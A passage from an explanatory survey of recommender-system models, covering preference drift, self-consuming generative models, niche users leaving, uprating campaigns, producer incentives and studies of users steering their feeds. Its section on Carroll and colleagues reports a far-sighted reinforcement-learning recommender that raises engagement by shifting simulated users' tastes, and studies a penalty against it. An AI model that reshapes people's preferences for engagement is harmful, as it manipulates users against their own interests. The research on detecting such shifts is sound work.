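The models also differ on the effect of random recommendations. In the news model, a random feed leaves the user close to neutral. Dean and Morgenstern cite a proof that, under biased assimilation, a population splits into two opposed camps even if everyone sees the same randomly chosen content. Their own mixture avoids this split because the platform fits it to each user.

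A rule based on boredom would reverse the prediction for repeated items. If each crime video made a user less interested in the next one, showing her only crime videos would push her towards other genres. People probably get hooked on some things and tired of others, so a single rule for all content is unlikely to be right.

Several models support the narrower claim that systems tend to move tastes more when they concentrate on whatever has worked so far. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a system designed as if tastes were fixed, although its users' tastes drift towards what it recommends. Under some conditions the system still learns what the population likes, but algorithms that explore less can polarise users. This agrees with the results on news and on matrix factorisation, although all these models assume that users are drawn in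 some way to what the system recommends or rates highly.

### When the system generates the content itself

A recommender can only recommend items in its catalogue, but a generative model can produce more of whatever users pick. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers train such a model on its own most popular output while users' tastes drift towards that output.

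In each round, the model generates several candidates and users pick one, favouring those that match their preferences. The two updates are:

- The new model's output is a mixture of the picked items and a fixed set of reference data, such as real photographs.
- The new preferences are a weighted average of the old preferences and the average features of the new model's output.

Suppose a model produces equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and its users start with a preference of 0.6 for cats and 0.4 for dogs. Users choose from many candidates, and a picture's chance of being picked is proportional to *e* to the power of 5 times the preference for that animal. In each round, preferences move a tenth of the way towards the model's output. Without reference data, the share of cats rises from 50% to 73%, 89%, 97% and 99.5% over four rounds. If users had started with a preference of 0.4 for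 cats and 0.6 for dogs, the share of dogs would have risen in the same way.

Wei and colleagues prove that, for every item, this process has a fixed point where the model produces only that item and users prefer it. If an item already dominates the output, users' preferences are close to it, and no other item has the same features, its share of the output grows to 100%.

For Kalimeris and colleagues, a stable fixed point would have been desirable because tastes would stop becoming more extreme. Here the stable fixed points are the worst outcomes, so convergence alone does not show that the result is desirable.

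If 90% of the training data in the example are reference data, here real photographs split evenly between cats and dogs, the share of cats rises to only 52% and then returns to 50%. The even mixture remains stable in this example as long as the model's own output makes up less than about 29% of the training data.

The general proof shows that the process has a single fixed point and reaches it from any start if the share of generated data is small enough. With the paper's experimental setting for how sharply users choose, that share would have to be below one in ten billion. The experiments used shares of 10% and more, so the theorem doesn't cover them, although their results support the idea.

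In these experiments, Wei and colleagues used simulated users and retrained an image model on a standard set of small images in ten classes. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes and there were no reference data, aeroplanes grew from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. With 90% reference data, the classes kept nearly equal shares of the output in both cases.

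Reference data cost money, so Wei and colleagues also developed an algorithm to find the cheapest reference set that keeps chosen classes above a minimum share. For each possible share of generated data in the training set, it finds the cheapest reference set that would suffice even if the generated data contributed as little as possible to those classes.

The goal in one test was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more each:

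| Reference data | Generated share | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of every class | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal amounts of every class | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the algorithm | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

By the paper's formula, the four protected classes make up about 97% of the algorithm's reference set. Users' picks and the rest of the generated output supply the other six classes.

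If the process has only one fixed point, users' original tastes don't affect where it ends, so whoever chooses the reference data determines what users eventually like. This may be acceptable for pictures of frogs and trucks but less acceptable for news or political opinions.

### Fixed points without strategies

The equilibria that Wei and colleagues describe are fixed points of their process, not equilibria of a game. The users in these models follow a formula. They don't choose what to like, and they don't skip a video to influence later recommendations, so it makes no sense to ask whether they could gain by changing their strategy.

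In the menu model, the platform pursues a goal but the user responds mechanically, so the platform is solving an optimisation problem, not playing a game. To model drift as a game, a modeller would have to give users views about their own future tastes. The nature lover might then refuse the first crime video because she would rather not become someone who watches only crime.

### By which tastes to judge the outcome

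If tastes are fixed, a modeller can compare two feeds by asking which one the user likes more. With drift, each feed produces a different user. Consider again the viewer who starts at (0.6, 0.8), and three feeds that the platform could show her for a long time:

| Feed | Value per video by her tastes at the time | Value per video by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Only crime | 1.00 | 0.60 |
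| Only nature | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The mixture that keeps her tastes in place | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The mixture is the worst of the three by her tastes at the time, but the best by her original tastes. Asking her afterwards doesn't settle which is best, because people will end up approving of any feed that shifts their tastes far enough towards what it shows. After a year of crime videos she would value crime at 1 and nature at 0, and after a year of nature videos the reverse.

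Judging recommendations by a user's original tastes has the opposite fault, because it gives no credit for anything she learns to enjoy. A person who comes to love jazz through a music service has gained something her earlier self could not have valued. Ordinary engagement measures don't solve this problem, because they count the current reaction and assign no value, positive or negative, to the change in taste that produced it.

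### Estimating and penalising shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that designers estimate, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change users' tastes. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers a user's current preferences from her history, predicts her next choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats the process. By running the model with a different recommender, designers can simulate how her tastes would change. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but it learns from the data how preferences change.

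To judge the results, they list some shifts that seem safe and treat large departures from them as a warning, rather than trying to define a bad shift. One crude benchmark is no change at all. Another is how the user's tastes would develop under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts.

They then reward the recommender for choosing items that the user would value by her current, original and "natural" tastes, weighted equally. A system that overwrites her tastes scores well only on her current tastes.

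They tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that they expect the recommendations to satisfy. The simulation also made users with certain tastes more predictable and thus more profitable. The short-sighted recommender maximised immediate engagement, and the far-sighted one planned ahead using reinforcement learning:

| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By "natural" tastes | Total |
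|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but users judging by their original tastes would have found its recommendations worthless. It drove the whole group's tastes into one narrow region. The short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so preventing a system from planning ahead would reduce the problem but not remove it.

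The penalty reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by about 30%, enough for a company to notice. The penalised system's total is high partly because the designers trained it to maximise that total. But the ranking doesn't depend much on weighting the three measures equally. If the other two measures split the remaining weight equally, the far-sighted system scores higher with the penalty than without it unless current tastes get more than about 73% of the weight.

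These figures come from training on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the systems on the learned model of users instead, the penalty still worked, raising the total from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model's estimates were 7.17 without the penalty and 15.15 with it. It ranked the two systems correctly, but its estimate for the more harmful one was more than twice the actual total. Such an error is dangerous in a safety test because it makes a harmful system look safer than it is.

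The simulation shows that the method can work when manipulating users benefits the recommender, a condition the researchers built into the environment. They acknowledge that this condition may not hold on real platforms, that real tastes change in more complex ways, and that nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly to check the estimates. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured the extent of unwanted influence in practice. Showing that a user watches more of a topic isn't enough to measure it, since the system may have found a taste the user already had.

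The main objection to the penalty is that some shifts are welcome. The penalty would count against a service that taught someone to enjoy jazz or follow foreign news. Carroll and colleagues accept this and say they don't want systems that try to keep people's tastes static. They defend the penalty as a cautious choice for designers who can't yet tell good shifts from bad ones, and suggest that a large departure from the safe list should prompt an investigation.

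The "natural" benchmark, which is meant to allow for ordinary change, is not neutral, because random recommendations reflect the catalogue. If most uploads are prank videos, a user's "natural" tastes will drift towards pranks, and the penalty will favour a recommender that satisfies those tastes.

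## Adding other users and content producers to the model

Most of the models so far leave out other users and content producers. In reality, all users share one trained recommender, so each person's recommendations depend on what other people do. The producers who supply the items also respond to the algorithm.

A model with one user may still be adequate if the platform has plenty of data on similar users and the catalogue changes little over the period studied. It can wrongly predict what a user with unusual tastes can achieve by changing only her own behaviour, or what the feed will contain once producers have adapted.

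### How a shared recommender loses niche users

Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, divide users into a popular group, who like popular items, and a niche group, who like niche items. These tastes never change. Each time a user arrives, the recommender guesses her group from a list of numbers that describes her, and shows her items that group likes. People in her actual group then become slightly more likely to visit in future if the guess was right, and slightly less likely if it was wrong.

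The recommender retrains quickly and users change their habits slowly, so at any moment the recommender is the best fit to its current visitors. A group's visits increase when the recommender's predictions are correct for more than half of its members, and decrease when they are wrong for more than half.

Suppose each niche visit moves the average niche user's score one unit towards "niche", and each popular visit moves it *s* units towards "popular". The value of *s* depends on how alike the two groups look to the recommender. Niche visits then increase only if

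niche visits / popular visits > *s*

Let *s* be 0.5, and suppose everyone visits on half of all days. A niche group with 40% of the users makes 0.67 visits for each visit by popular users, so it visits more and more. A group with 30% makes only 0.43, so its visits decline. At these visit rates, the niche group's visits decline if popular users make up more than two thirds of the total. If popular users start to visit every day while niche users still come every other day, this threshold falls to one half, and the 40% group begins to leave too.

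In the paper, *s* also changes as the recommender retrains. In one simulation with two groups of equal size, the threshold for the popular share started at 0.532, so both groups visited more often. By the time their visiting rates had risen from 0.5 to about 0.60 and 0.51, the threshold had dropped to 0.49. The niche group then began to leave and eventually disappeared, although engineers who ended their test early would have seen both groups growing.

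Play can end with both groups visiting at the highest rate, or with one group visiting at the highest rate and the other no longer visiting. Tipping points lie between these fixed points. In the example with a 40% niche group, once popular users visit every day, niche users will all gradually stop visiting unless they visit on more than 75% of days.

The two groups can't both disappear. For that to happen, the recommender would have to be wrong about most members of each group, but then reversing all its answers would fit the data better. If *s* is negative, data from either group help the recommender recognise the other, and both groups stay as long as this remains true as visiting rates change.

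Shashidhar and colleagues compared the model with about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche music left (were inactive for 30 days), versus a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. When the researchers fitted the model to these data, it predicted that niche users would leave. This shows that the data meet the model's conditions, but not that poor recommendations caused the departures. Niche listeners may also have left because of gaps in the catalogue.

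In the feed game, the platform loses minutes when a user leaves, which gives it a reason to improve the feed. With other users in the model, the departure of a niche user also deprives the recommender of data that would have helped it serve others like her, so the feed gets worse for the niche users who stay.

### Why honest ratings can fail a minority

Niche users are too few to correct the recommender by themselves, but users in the majority might correct it for them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* analyses campaigns in which people deliberately interact with content they think the algorithm suppresses. In its survey of 100 platform users, 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

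The model starts from a table of ratings. In the following example, each user likes exactly one item:

| Group | Users | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans of A | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fans of B | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fans of C | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fans of D | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No platform can collect every rating, so it summarises the table by a few patterns of taste. A pattern's strength, called its singular value, measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. Here it is the square root of the number of fans, so the strengths are 10, 10, 4 and 3. Suppose the platform can learn only patterns with a strength above 5. It then keeps the patterns for A and B and treats the fans of C and D as people who like nothing. Since all items look equally good for them, it shows them one of the most popular, A or B.

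Fans of A and B get what they want, and the other 25 users get something worth 0 to them, so the total value is 200 out of a possible 225. In the signalling game, minority users did worse because they hid a mainstream taste, but here they rate everything honestly and still get poor recommendations.

### When uprating helps

Suppose some fans of A and B rate C at 0.9, although they don't care for it. With 12 participants, six from each group, the strength of the third-strongest pattern is just under 5 and nothing changes. With a seventh fan of A, the strength rises to 5.06. The platform then learns that C has its own audience and recommends C to the 16 people who like it. Fans of A and B still get their favourites, because they rate those at 1. The total value rises to 216.

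Nobody is worse off, but the nine fans of D gain nothing. The paper's guarantee similarly covers the majority and one group of "picky" users, who like a single item that nobody else likes. It holds under these conditions:

- The false rating *η* is lower than every majority user's rating of her own favourite. Otherwise, participants might start to get the item they are promoting.
- The platform's limit is above the strength of every minority pattern, so that the minority needs help, and its square is less than min(*σ*², *η*²*k* + *F*) − *η*√*n* × *V*.

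In this formula, *σ* is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, *k* is the number of participants, and *F* is the sum of the squared ratings from the item's real fans. *n* is the number of popular items, and *V* is the highest total rating that participants give to any one of them. *V* is lower when participants have varied tastes. If they all like the same popular item, their ratings for C look more like part of a taste for that item.

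The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the example, with participants drawn equally from both groups, the formula requires at least 52 people, four times as many as are needed. Participants would have trouble checking the conditions, because they don't know the platform's limit or how strong each pattern is. The paper gives a procedure for choosing *η* that tolerates small errors in estimates of these quantities.

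Although the campaign is a protest, the platform gains from it. If the platform's payoff is the value of its recommendations to users, it rises from 200 to 216. If the payoff is engagement, measured as the sum of all ratings, the 13 false ratings add 11.7. This second gain arises because false ratings count as engagement, and it would be worth little to an advertiser whose adverts reached users who only pretended to like an item.

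In the model, rating takes no effort. If uprating takes some effort, but less than each participant thinks the help is worth, a campaign of 13 participants can be a Nash equilibrium, because it fails if any one of them stops. Nobody taking part is also an equilibrium, since one person's false rating changes nothing. Whoever runs a campaign therefore has to persuade people that enough others will join.

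The paper also simulates a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. The researchers trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books. It was at least partly right for 98.8% of test users, but it often missed niche books when popular ones were available. The researchers altered the training data to simulate 80% of the readers of popular books promoting ten niche authors, including Allan Stratton. Before the change, the model recommended a book by Stratton to 2 of the 21 test readers who had chosen it. Afterwards, it recommended the book to all 21. Overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%.

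This suggests that uprating can work outside the simple model. However, few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, and the experiment didn't try smaller campaigns. The results for each author also come from only 10 to 26 test users.

### Why producers stop making an effort

A recommender can only show content that people make, even if it has complete information about users' tastes. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, by Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, models producers who upload something new in every round and choose how much effort to put in. A producer earns 1 whenever the platform recommends them. Effort *e* reduces their payoff by *e* to the power *c*, whether or not anyone sees the content, and producers discount later rounds by δ.

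The platform must choose a producer before it knows how good the new item is, so it relies on past quality. Under Hedge, the random method described earlier, the learning rate *η* determines how much each unit of past quality raises a producer's odds of being chosen. EXP3 is the version of Hedge for a platform that observes only the reaction to the item it showed.

One unit of extra effort today raises a producer's chance of being chosen in each later round by at most *η*. With discounting, all those later gains together are worth at most *η* × δ/(1 − δ). In equilibrium, effort can't cost more than it brings, which gives

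effort ≤ (*η* × δ/(1 − δ))^(1/(*c* − 1))

Random exploration by the platform lowers this limit slightly. With δ = 0.9 and *c* = 2, the limit is nine times the learning rate *η*. Standard versions of Hedge reduce the learning rate over time, for example in proportion to 1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds. If *η* equals that fraction, effort is at most 0.09 after 10,000 rounds and 0.009 after a million. Hu and colleagues prove a similar decline for EXP3.

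The learning rate falls because small steps keep the platform's regret low. But regret is calculated with the producers' content held fixed, just as the user's visits were held fixed in the visits game. If all producers have stopped trying, the platform can have almost no regret and still show poor content.

Hu and colleagues report that raising the learning rate to solve this problem may leave the game without a simple equilibrium in which all producers behave the same way. They instead propose a rule that permanently stops recommending any producer whose content falls below a quality threshold.

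Suppose ten equally good producers share the recommendations. Effort in this round earns a producer a place in the next, which is worth δ/10 = 0.09 now. With *c* = 2, producers will therefore meet any threshold below 0.3, since 0.3² = 0.09. A threshold just below 0.3 keeps their effort close to 0.3 in every round except the last, when there is no next round. If the threshold is higher, they may prefer to make no effort and accept removal.

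This arrangement still works when the players know which round is last, unlike cooperation in the feed game. Because the platform has committed to its rule, a place in the last round is still worth having, and producers work in the second-to-last round to keep it.

With 100 producers, the highest workable threshold falls to about 0.095, because each gets a smaller share of the recommendations. A single threshold also makes all producers cater to the average user, so Hu and colleagues design a second rule that gives each producer an individual standard and an audience. Suppose ten producers serve two equally large audiences whose tastes have nothing in common, with δ = 0.9 and *c* = 4. By the paper's formulas, users get a value of about 0.39 per item under the single threshold and about 0.82 when producers specialise.

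Both rules require the platform to observe the quality of everything producers make, including items it doesn't show. Real platforms mostly observe clicks and watch time. A platform that based its threshold on these would reward effort to hold attention, and might permanently remove a good producer after a run of bad luck. Hu and colleagues leave learning from partial or noisy feedback to later work.

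### Producers who switch topics

Producers also decide what to make. *Content Provider Dynamics and Coordination in Recommendation Ecosystems* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2020) models a platform where each author writes about one topic and readers are shown the best article on the topic they want. An author's income depends on the number of readers and how much each reader is worth to that author. One author at a time switches to a topic that pays better.

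This process always ends in a pure Nash equilibrium, where each author settles on a single topic. The proof assumes that, on any topic, a better article never earns its author less per reader than a worse one. Without that assumption, authors may keep switching topics forever.

The equilibrium they reach can be good or bad for readers. In the paper's example, 60% of readers want topic 1 and 40% want topic 2:

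| | Quality on topic 1 | Quality on topic 2 | Income per reader on topic 1 | Income per reader on topic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Author 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1 |

If author 1 covers topic 1 and author 2 covers topic 2, readers get an average quality of about 0.73. If both write about topic 2, they split its readers and each earns 0.2. Author 1 would also earn 0.2 from topic 1, and author 2 would earn only 0.12, so neither gains by switching. This is also an equilibrium, although 60% of readers get nothing and average quality is only 0.13. It exists only because author 1 earns exactly the same from either topic, so a slightly higher income from topic 1 would remove it. However, Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that the gap between the best and worst equilibria can be arbitrarily large.

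Authors may take a very long time to reach an equilibrium. With *T* topics and *P* authors, some sequences of profitable switches have at least ((*T* − 2)/*P* + 1)*ᴾ* steps. For 42 topics and 20 authors, that is 3²⁰ steps, or about 3.5 billion. In these sequences, a strong author takes over a weaker author's topic. The weaker author retreats to a fallback topic and starts working through the others again, so each move by a strong author sets off many moves by weaker ones.

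This is a worst case, and authors may usually settle much faster. But demand shifts and authors join and leave, so a real service may change before its authors settle. Ben-Porat and colleagues suggest that platforms advise authors on what to write about, and give a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium. The algorithm requires knowing how good each author would be on every topic, and it doesn't necessarily find the equilibrium that is best for readers.

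### Effects on the user and the platform

These additions change what the user and the platform can achieve in the feed game. Suppose producers put in less effort, so that a visit to a feed without tempting items is worth 2 to the user instead of 3. A platform that commits first then lowers *x* to 0.15 and gets fewer minutes, as it did when a rival app reduced the net value of a visit by the same amount. The user's surplus falls from 7.2 to 3.9, even though the feed contains fewer tempting items. The user and the platform cannot recover these losses by changing how they deal with each other, because the losses come from the producers' incentives.

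A user can achieve less alone when she shares a recommender with others. If she likes item C, she can't get it by rating it honestly, and threatening to leave won't help if the platform hasn't identified users like her as a distinct group. Whether the platform can detect her tastes depends on how many other users behave in ways that reveal them.

Each of the four models keeps part of the service simple:

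| Model | Users | Producers | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shashidhar and colleagues | Visit more or less often by a fixed rule | None | Retrains on current visitors |
| *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* | Rate honestly or join a campaign | None, as the catalogue is fixed | Drops weak patterns of taste |
| Hu and colleagues | Arrive at random and don't strategise | Choose effort and plan ahead | Learns slowly or enforces a threshold |
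| Ben-Porat and colleagues | Want each topic in fixed proportions | Switch topics for immediate gain | Shows the best item on each topic |

None of them, and none of the models in earlier sections, combines strategic users, drifting tastes and strategic producers under one shared recommender. These combinations could matter. If niche users leave, producers who serve them lose readers and may switch to popular topics, which would give the remaining niche users another reason to leave. An uprating campaign might reverse this by making the niche audience look larger to producers than it is, but producers might return to popular topics once the campaign ended.

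## Testing the models on people

Testing whether the models describe real people requires evidence that users try to steer their recommendations, that steering changes what they see, and that users and platforms reach the equilibrium a model predicts. Each claim needs separate evidence because a user may try to steer a feed that doesn't respond to her, and a feed may respond to her without the two ever settling into an equilibrium.

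### What would show that users steer

A naive user reacts only to the item, so the clearest sign of strategic behaviour would be a person treating the same song differently when given a different description of the algorithm. A strategic user should also behave differently when she expects more recommendations to follow, because her reaction can influence only future recommendations.

Researchers can seldom make either comparison from a platform's own records. When a company changes its algorithm, the recommended items change too, so users may be reacting to the new algorithm or to the new items. Cen and colleagues describe a new algorithm that gets more likes than the old one. Users may enjoy the new recommendations less and be pressing "like" more often to push the algorithm towards something else, but the company would conclude that they prefer the new recommendations. The records also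 don't show what each user believed about the algorithm.

A platform could change how it explains the algorithm to some users without changing the algorithm itself. But if those users then behaved differently, the algorithm would learn from their behaviour, and their recommendations would soon differ too.

### The music-player experiment

In their 2024 experiment, Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a music player that picked songs at random, whatever the listener did. The songs came from a bank of 196 chart songs in 16 genres. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme values. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs, or jump ahead within them.

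The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study aimed to learn what the general population likes, so these participants had no recommendations to influence.

In the first session, a warm-up, the researchers told all participants to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second session, they randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. They repeated the warm-up instruction to one group, told another that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told the third that it would give more weight to how long people spent on each song.

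None of this should affect a naive listener. The effects on the second session were:

| Measure | Expecting recommendations, compared with not expecting them | Told that likes count, compared with no description | Told that listening time counts, compared with no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 3.6 more | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer |
| Skips within five seconds | 3.0 more | No clear effect | No clear effect |
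| Other clicks on the player | 6.9 more | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Average time per song | About a fifth shorter | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Variation in time between songs | About a quarter smaller | Smaller, but uncertain | Larger, but uncertain |

A small change in the instructions nearly doubled the number of likes and dislikes people gave. Those who believed that likes counted gave an average of 11.7, compared with 6.4 among those who believed that listening time counted. The paper's abstract reports a ratio of 1.9, although these averages give 1.8.

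Participants who expected recommendations rated more songs and moved through them faster. A listener who wanted to give the algorithm as much information as possible in five minutes would do the same, though she would hear fewer songs she liked to the end.

People who used music services more than once a week gave 4.7 more ratings when they expected recommendations, while the others gave 1.5 more. This fits the strategic account, because frequent users probably have more to gain from good recommendations. The researchers had also expected younger people to respond more strongly, but found no consistent difference. Under-35s increased their quick skips by more than older participants did (5.6 compared with 1.3), but both groups rated more songs when they expected recommendations.

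### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

Participants in an experiment may guess what the researchers hope to see and do it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation for their results. Each person heard only one of the two stories about the study's purpose, and neither story explained how the algorithm worked, so participants had little basis for guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Yet expecting recommendations changed all five measures. People who learned that listening time counted also gave fewer likes, although their instructions didn't mention likes. A wish to please would also not obviously lead younger people to skip and older people to click.

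The argument from the two stories is convincing. The drop in likes is weaker evidence, because it rules out only the possibility that people did literally what the instructions mentioned. Someone who wanted to help the researchers' algorithm succeed would also focus on whatever it tracked and neglect the rest.

Under the theory, what an algorithm tracks should matter mainly to people who will get recommendations from it, so the descriptions should have had larger effects on the half of participants who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no sign of this, which they call surprising. They suggest that participants had learned from other services that ratings matter most, and so rated more songs whenever they cared about the outcome. Some may also have tried to steer the algorithm out of habit, even with nothing to gain.

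But the same result would appear if participants were simply following instructions. The data don't rule out either explanation, because the margin of error on the difference that was not found is about as large as the effects of the descriptions. The experiment gives good evidence that people behave differently when they expect recommendations, but weaker evidence that they tailor their behaviour to a particular algorithm to get better ones.

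The design also compares groups, so it can't show how many individuals acted strategically. Participants received an explanation of the algorithm, whereas users of real services have to work it out from experience.

Repeating the experiment with simulated people would be cheaper but might mislead. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared survey respondents with "digital twins", AI simulations of the same individuals. In a scenario that involved imagining doing a puzzle under time pressure, people's average answer moved by 1.2 points and the twins' by 0.6. The twins reacted more strongly than people in one of the three scenarios, but less strongly overall. Simulated listeners might therefore understate how much a new description of an algorithm changes behaviour.

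### What people report about their own feeds

After the sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% has a reported standard deviation of 19 percentage points, apparently across those ten sessions. The question also included two examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree.

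The individual answers are more persuasive than the percentage. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. The fixed-behaviour assumption fails for this participant, because the thumbs-up did not reflect their immediate reaction to the song. Others kept several YouTube accounts, used private browsing to protect their recommendations, or searched for a product on Google so that they would see adverts for it.

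Self-reports can also miss steering, because some people may adapt to an algorithm without noticing. In the same survey, 53% thought they had probably or definitely changed how they used the player between sessions. But participants who didn't report a change also gave more ratings when told that likes counted and fewer when told that listening time did.

Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users between December 2022 and January 2023 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Most had used TikTok for over a year, and the group was older than TikTok's typical audience. The researchers first tested their questions on groups of ten people. They never used the word "strategize" in the survey.

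About 60% reported doing something to influence their feed, including 21% who made sure to watch the kind of content they wanted more of and 17% who used likes, follows and similar signals. A naive user also watches what she likes, so the 60% probably includes people whom the fixed-behaviour assumption describes well enough.

Another question in the survey separates the two kinds of user better. Haupt and colleagues asked whether people would behave differently if TikTok had a private mode that kept no record of what they watched. A naive user would have no reason to. About 30% of respondents said they would. Ten would watch embarrassing or risky content, perhaps for privacy. Nine would watch things they didn't want filling their feed and nine would explore new topics, so by this stricter measure 18 of the 100 were holding back because of later recommendations. Another 14 would change nothing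 because they didn't want to lose personalisation, so they too were thinking about their future feed.

The survey also tested which topics people think the algorithm connects. Given only unrelated content to choose from, most participants would watch beard trimming in one scenario and weight loss in another to get more sports videos. To get fewer make-up videos, most would watch American football or weightlifting. More than half based their choices on which content is traditionally for men or for women. If TikTok's model doesn't connect beard trimming with sport, deliberately watching it won't get them more sports videos.

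Interview studies reveal more about why people steer their feeds, but their samples are too small and selective to show how common steering is. Haupt and colleagues cite work by Simpson and co-authors on LGBTQ+ users who try to make TikTok reflect particular parts of their identity. In research reviewed in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, people who realise that their actions shape their feed sometimes feel that the algorithm is spying on their thoughts. Kaplan and colleagues cite interviews in which other TikTok users complained that the "Not Interested" button did not stop unwanted and potentially damaging videos.

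### Does steering change the feed?

Audits with automated accounts show that TikTok's feed responds strongly to behaviour. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, some accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then watched every video on that topic in their feed. Over the next 200 videos, that topic made up 44.5% of the feed if it was cooking or sports betting and 38% if it was fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and sports betting and fitness made up 1.5% each.

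On TikTok, skipping and the "Not Interested" button both reduced the topic's share, and the button usually reduced it more. YouTube's button also reduced it. When the TikTok accounts went back to watching the topic, it returned in 5 of 15 runs after the button, compared with 11 after skipping.

These accounts differed from people in ways that probably matter. They had one topic of interest, rejected it at every opportunity and developed no new interest to replace it. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results. They also point out that the audit doesn't contradict the interviews, because a fall can be statistically clear and still be smaller than a user hoped.

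Findings about TikTok also become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small differences in how the accounts behaved affected the results. Data that the researchers obtained under European privacy law suggested that TikTok may ignore explicit actions, such as likes, in some audits. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that these actions have no effect for any user.

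Researchers also disagree about which user actions influence the feed most. Kaplan and colleagues cite an audit that found follows and watch time had the most influence. *AutoLike* (2025), which presents a tool that steers feeds automatically, cites an analysis of real TikTok data that found likes and follows had the most. That analysis classed only 30% to 50% of videos as personalised. If this is right, users had no influence over at least half of the feed.

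*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, the field experiment mentioned at the start, provides evidence from real users. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good, and users changed their behaviour. The recommender learned from this and shifted recommendations between categories of content. After the campaign ended, engagement remained different and the platform was more engaging, which was not the campaign's aim. The researchers combine several kinds of evidence to argue that persuasion or novelty alone can't explain this. Steering relies on changes in behaviour causing lasting changes in the feed, and the experiment supports that link, although its users weren't trying to steer.

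Steering can succeed without leaving the user better off. In the cooking test by Kaplan and colleagues, accounts that skipped got 32 cooking videos in every 200 and spent about a second on each, roughly 35 seconds in total. Accounts that used the button got only 9 or 10, but they watched each one before pressing it, which would take nearly five minutes if the videos lasted 30 seconds. Over those 200 videos, the button removed more cooking content than skipping did but took more of the user's time. A person could press the button immediately, but the audit didn't test whether that works as well. Cen and colleagues also leave open whether steering improves what users get.

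### The dispute over how strategic users are

Boutilier and colleagues, who wrote before the music-player experiment, expect strategic behaviour by users to be limited, "if existent at all". They disagree with Cen and colleagues partly over what counts as strategic. Boutilier and colleagues call an action strategic if it anticipates how another party will act or react. A listener may, for example, choose a song she doesn't much like to get more songs by the same artist. They call this planning if she believes the algorithm follows a fixed rule or serves her interests, but strategic if she thinks the system is promoting content for reasons other than her interests and tries to prevent that. Cen and colleagues call it strategic in both cases.

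The music-player experiment doesn't contradict Boutilier and colleagues under the narrower definition, because participants heard about an algorithm that would learn their tastes and had no particular reason to distrust it. Some survey answers do fit that definition. One YouTube user pressed "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, and sometimes left the room while a video played, so that the algorithm couldn't pigeonhole them. None of these surveys counted such behaviour separately, so it may well be rare.

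The fixed-behaviour assumption fails under both definitions because the listener's likes depend on what she believes about the algorithm. The difference between the definitions matters more for the choice of model. If users treat the algorithm as fixed, each solves a planning problem, and the interaction is a game only because the platform keeps adapting to them.

Boutilier and colleagues also expect users' strategic behaviour to be mostly cooperative, such as promoting a favourite artist, but this looks doubtful. Many people in the surveys by Cen and Haupt and their colleagues described steering their own feeds, and some of them were hiding their tastes. Some users do act on behalf of others, such as the TikTok users in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* who tried to counter the suppression of marginalised identities.

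Their prediction that users will rarely consider the system's true equilibrium is easier to accept. People who expect that watching beard-trimming videos will get them sport recommendations are acting on a rough theory of how the algorithm works, not calculating a best response to it.

### Does play reach an equilibrium?

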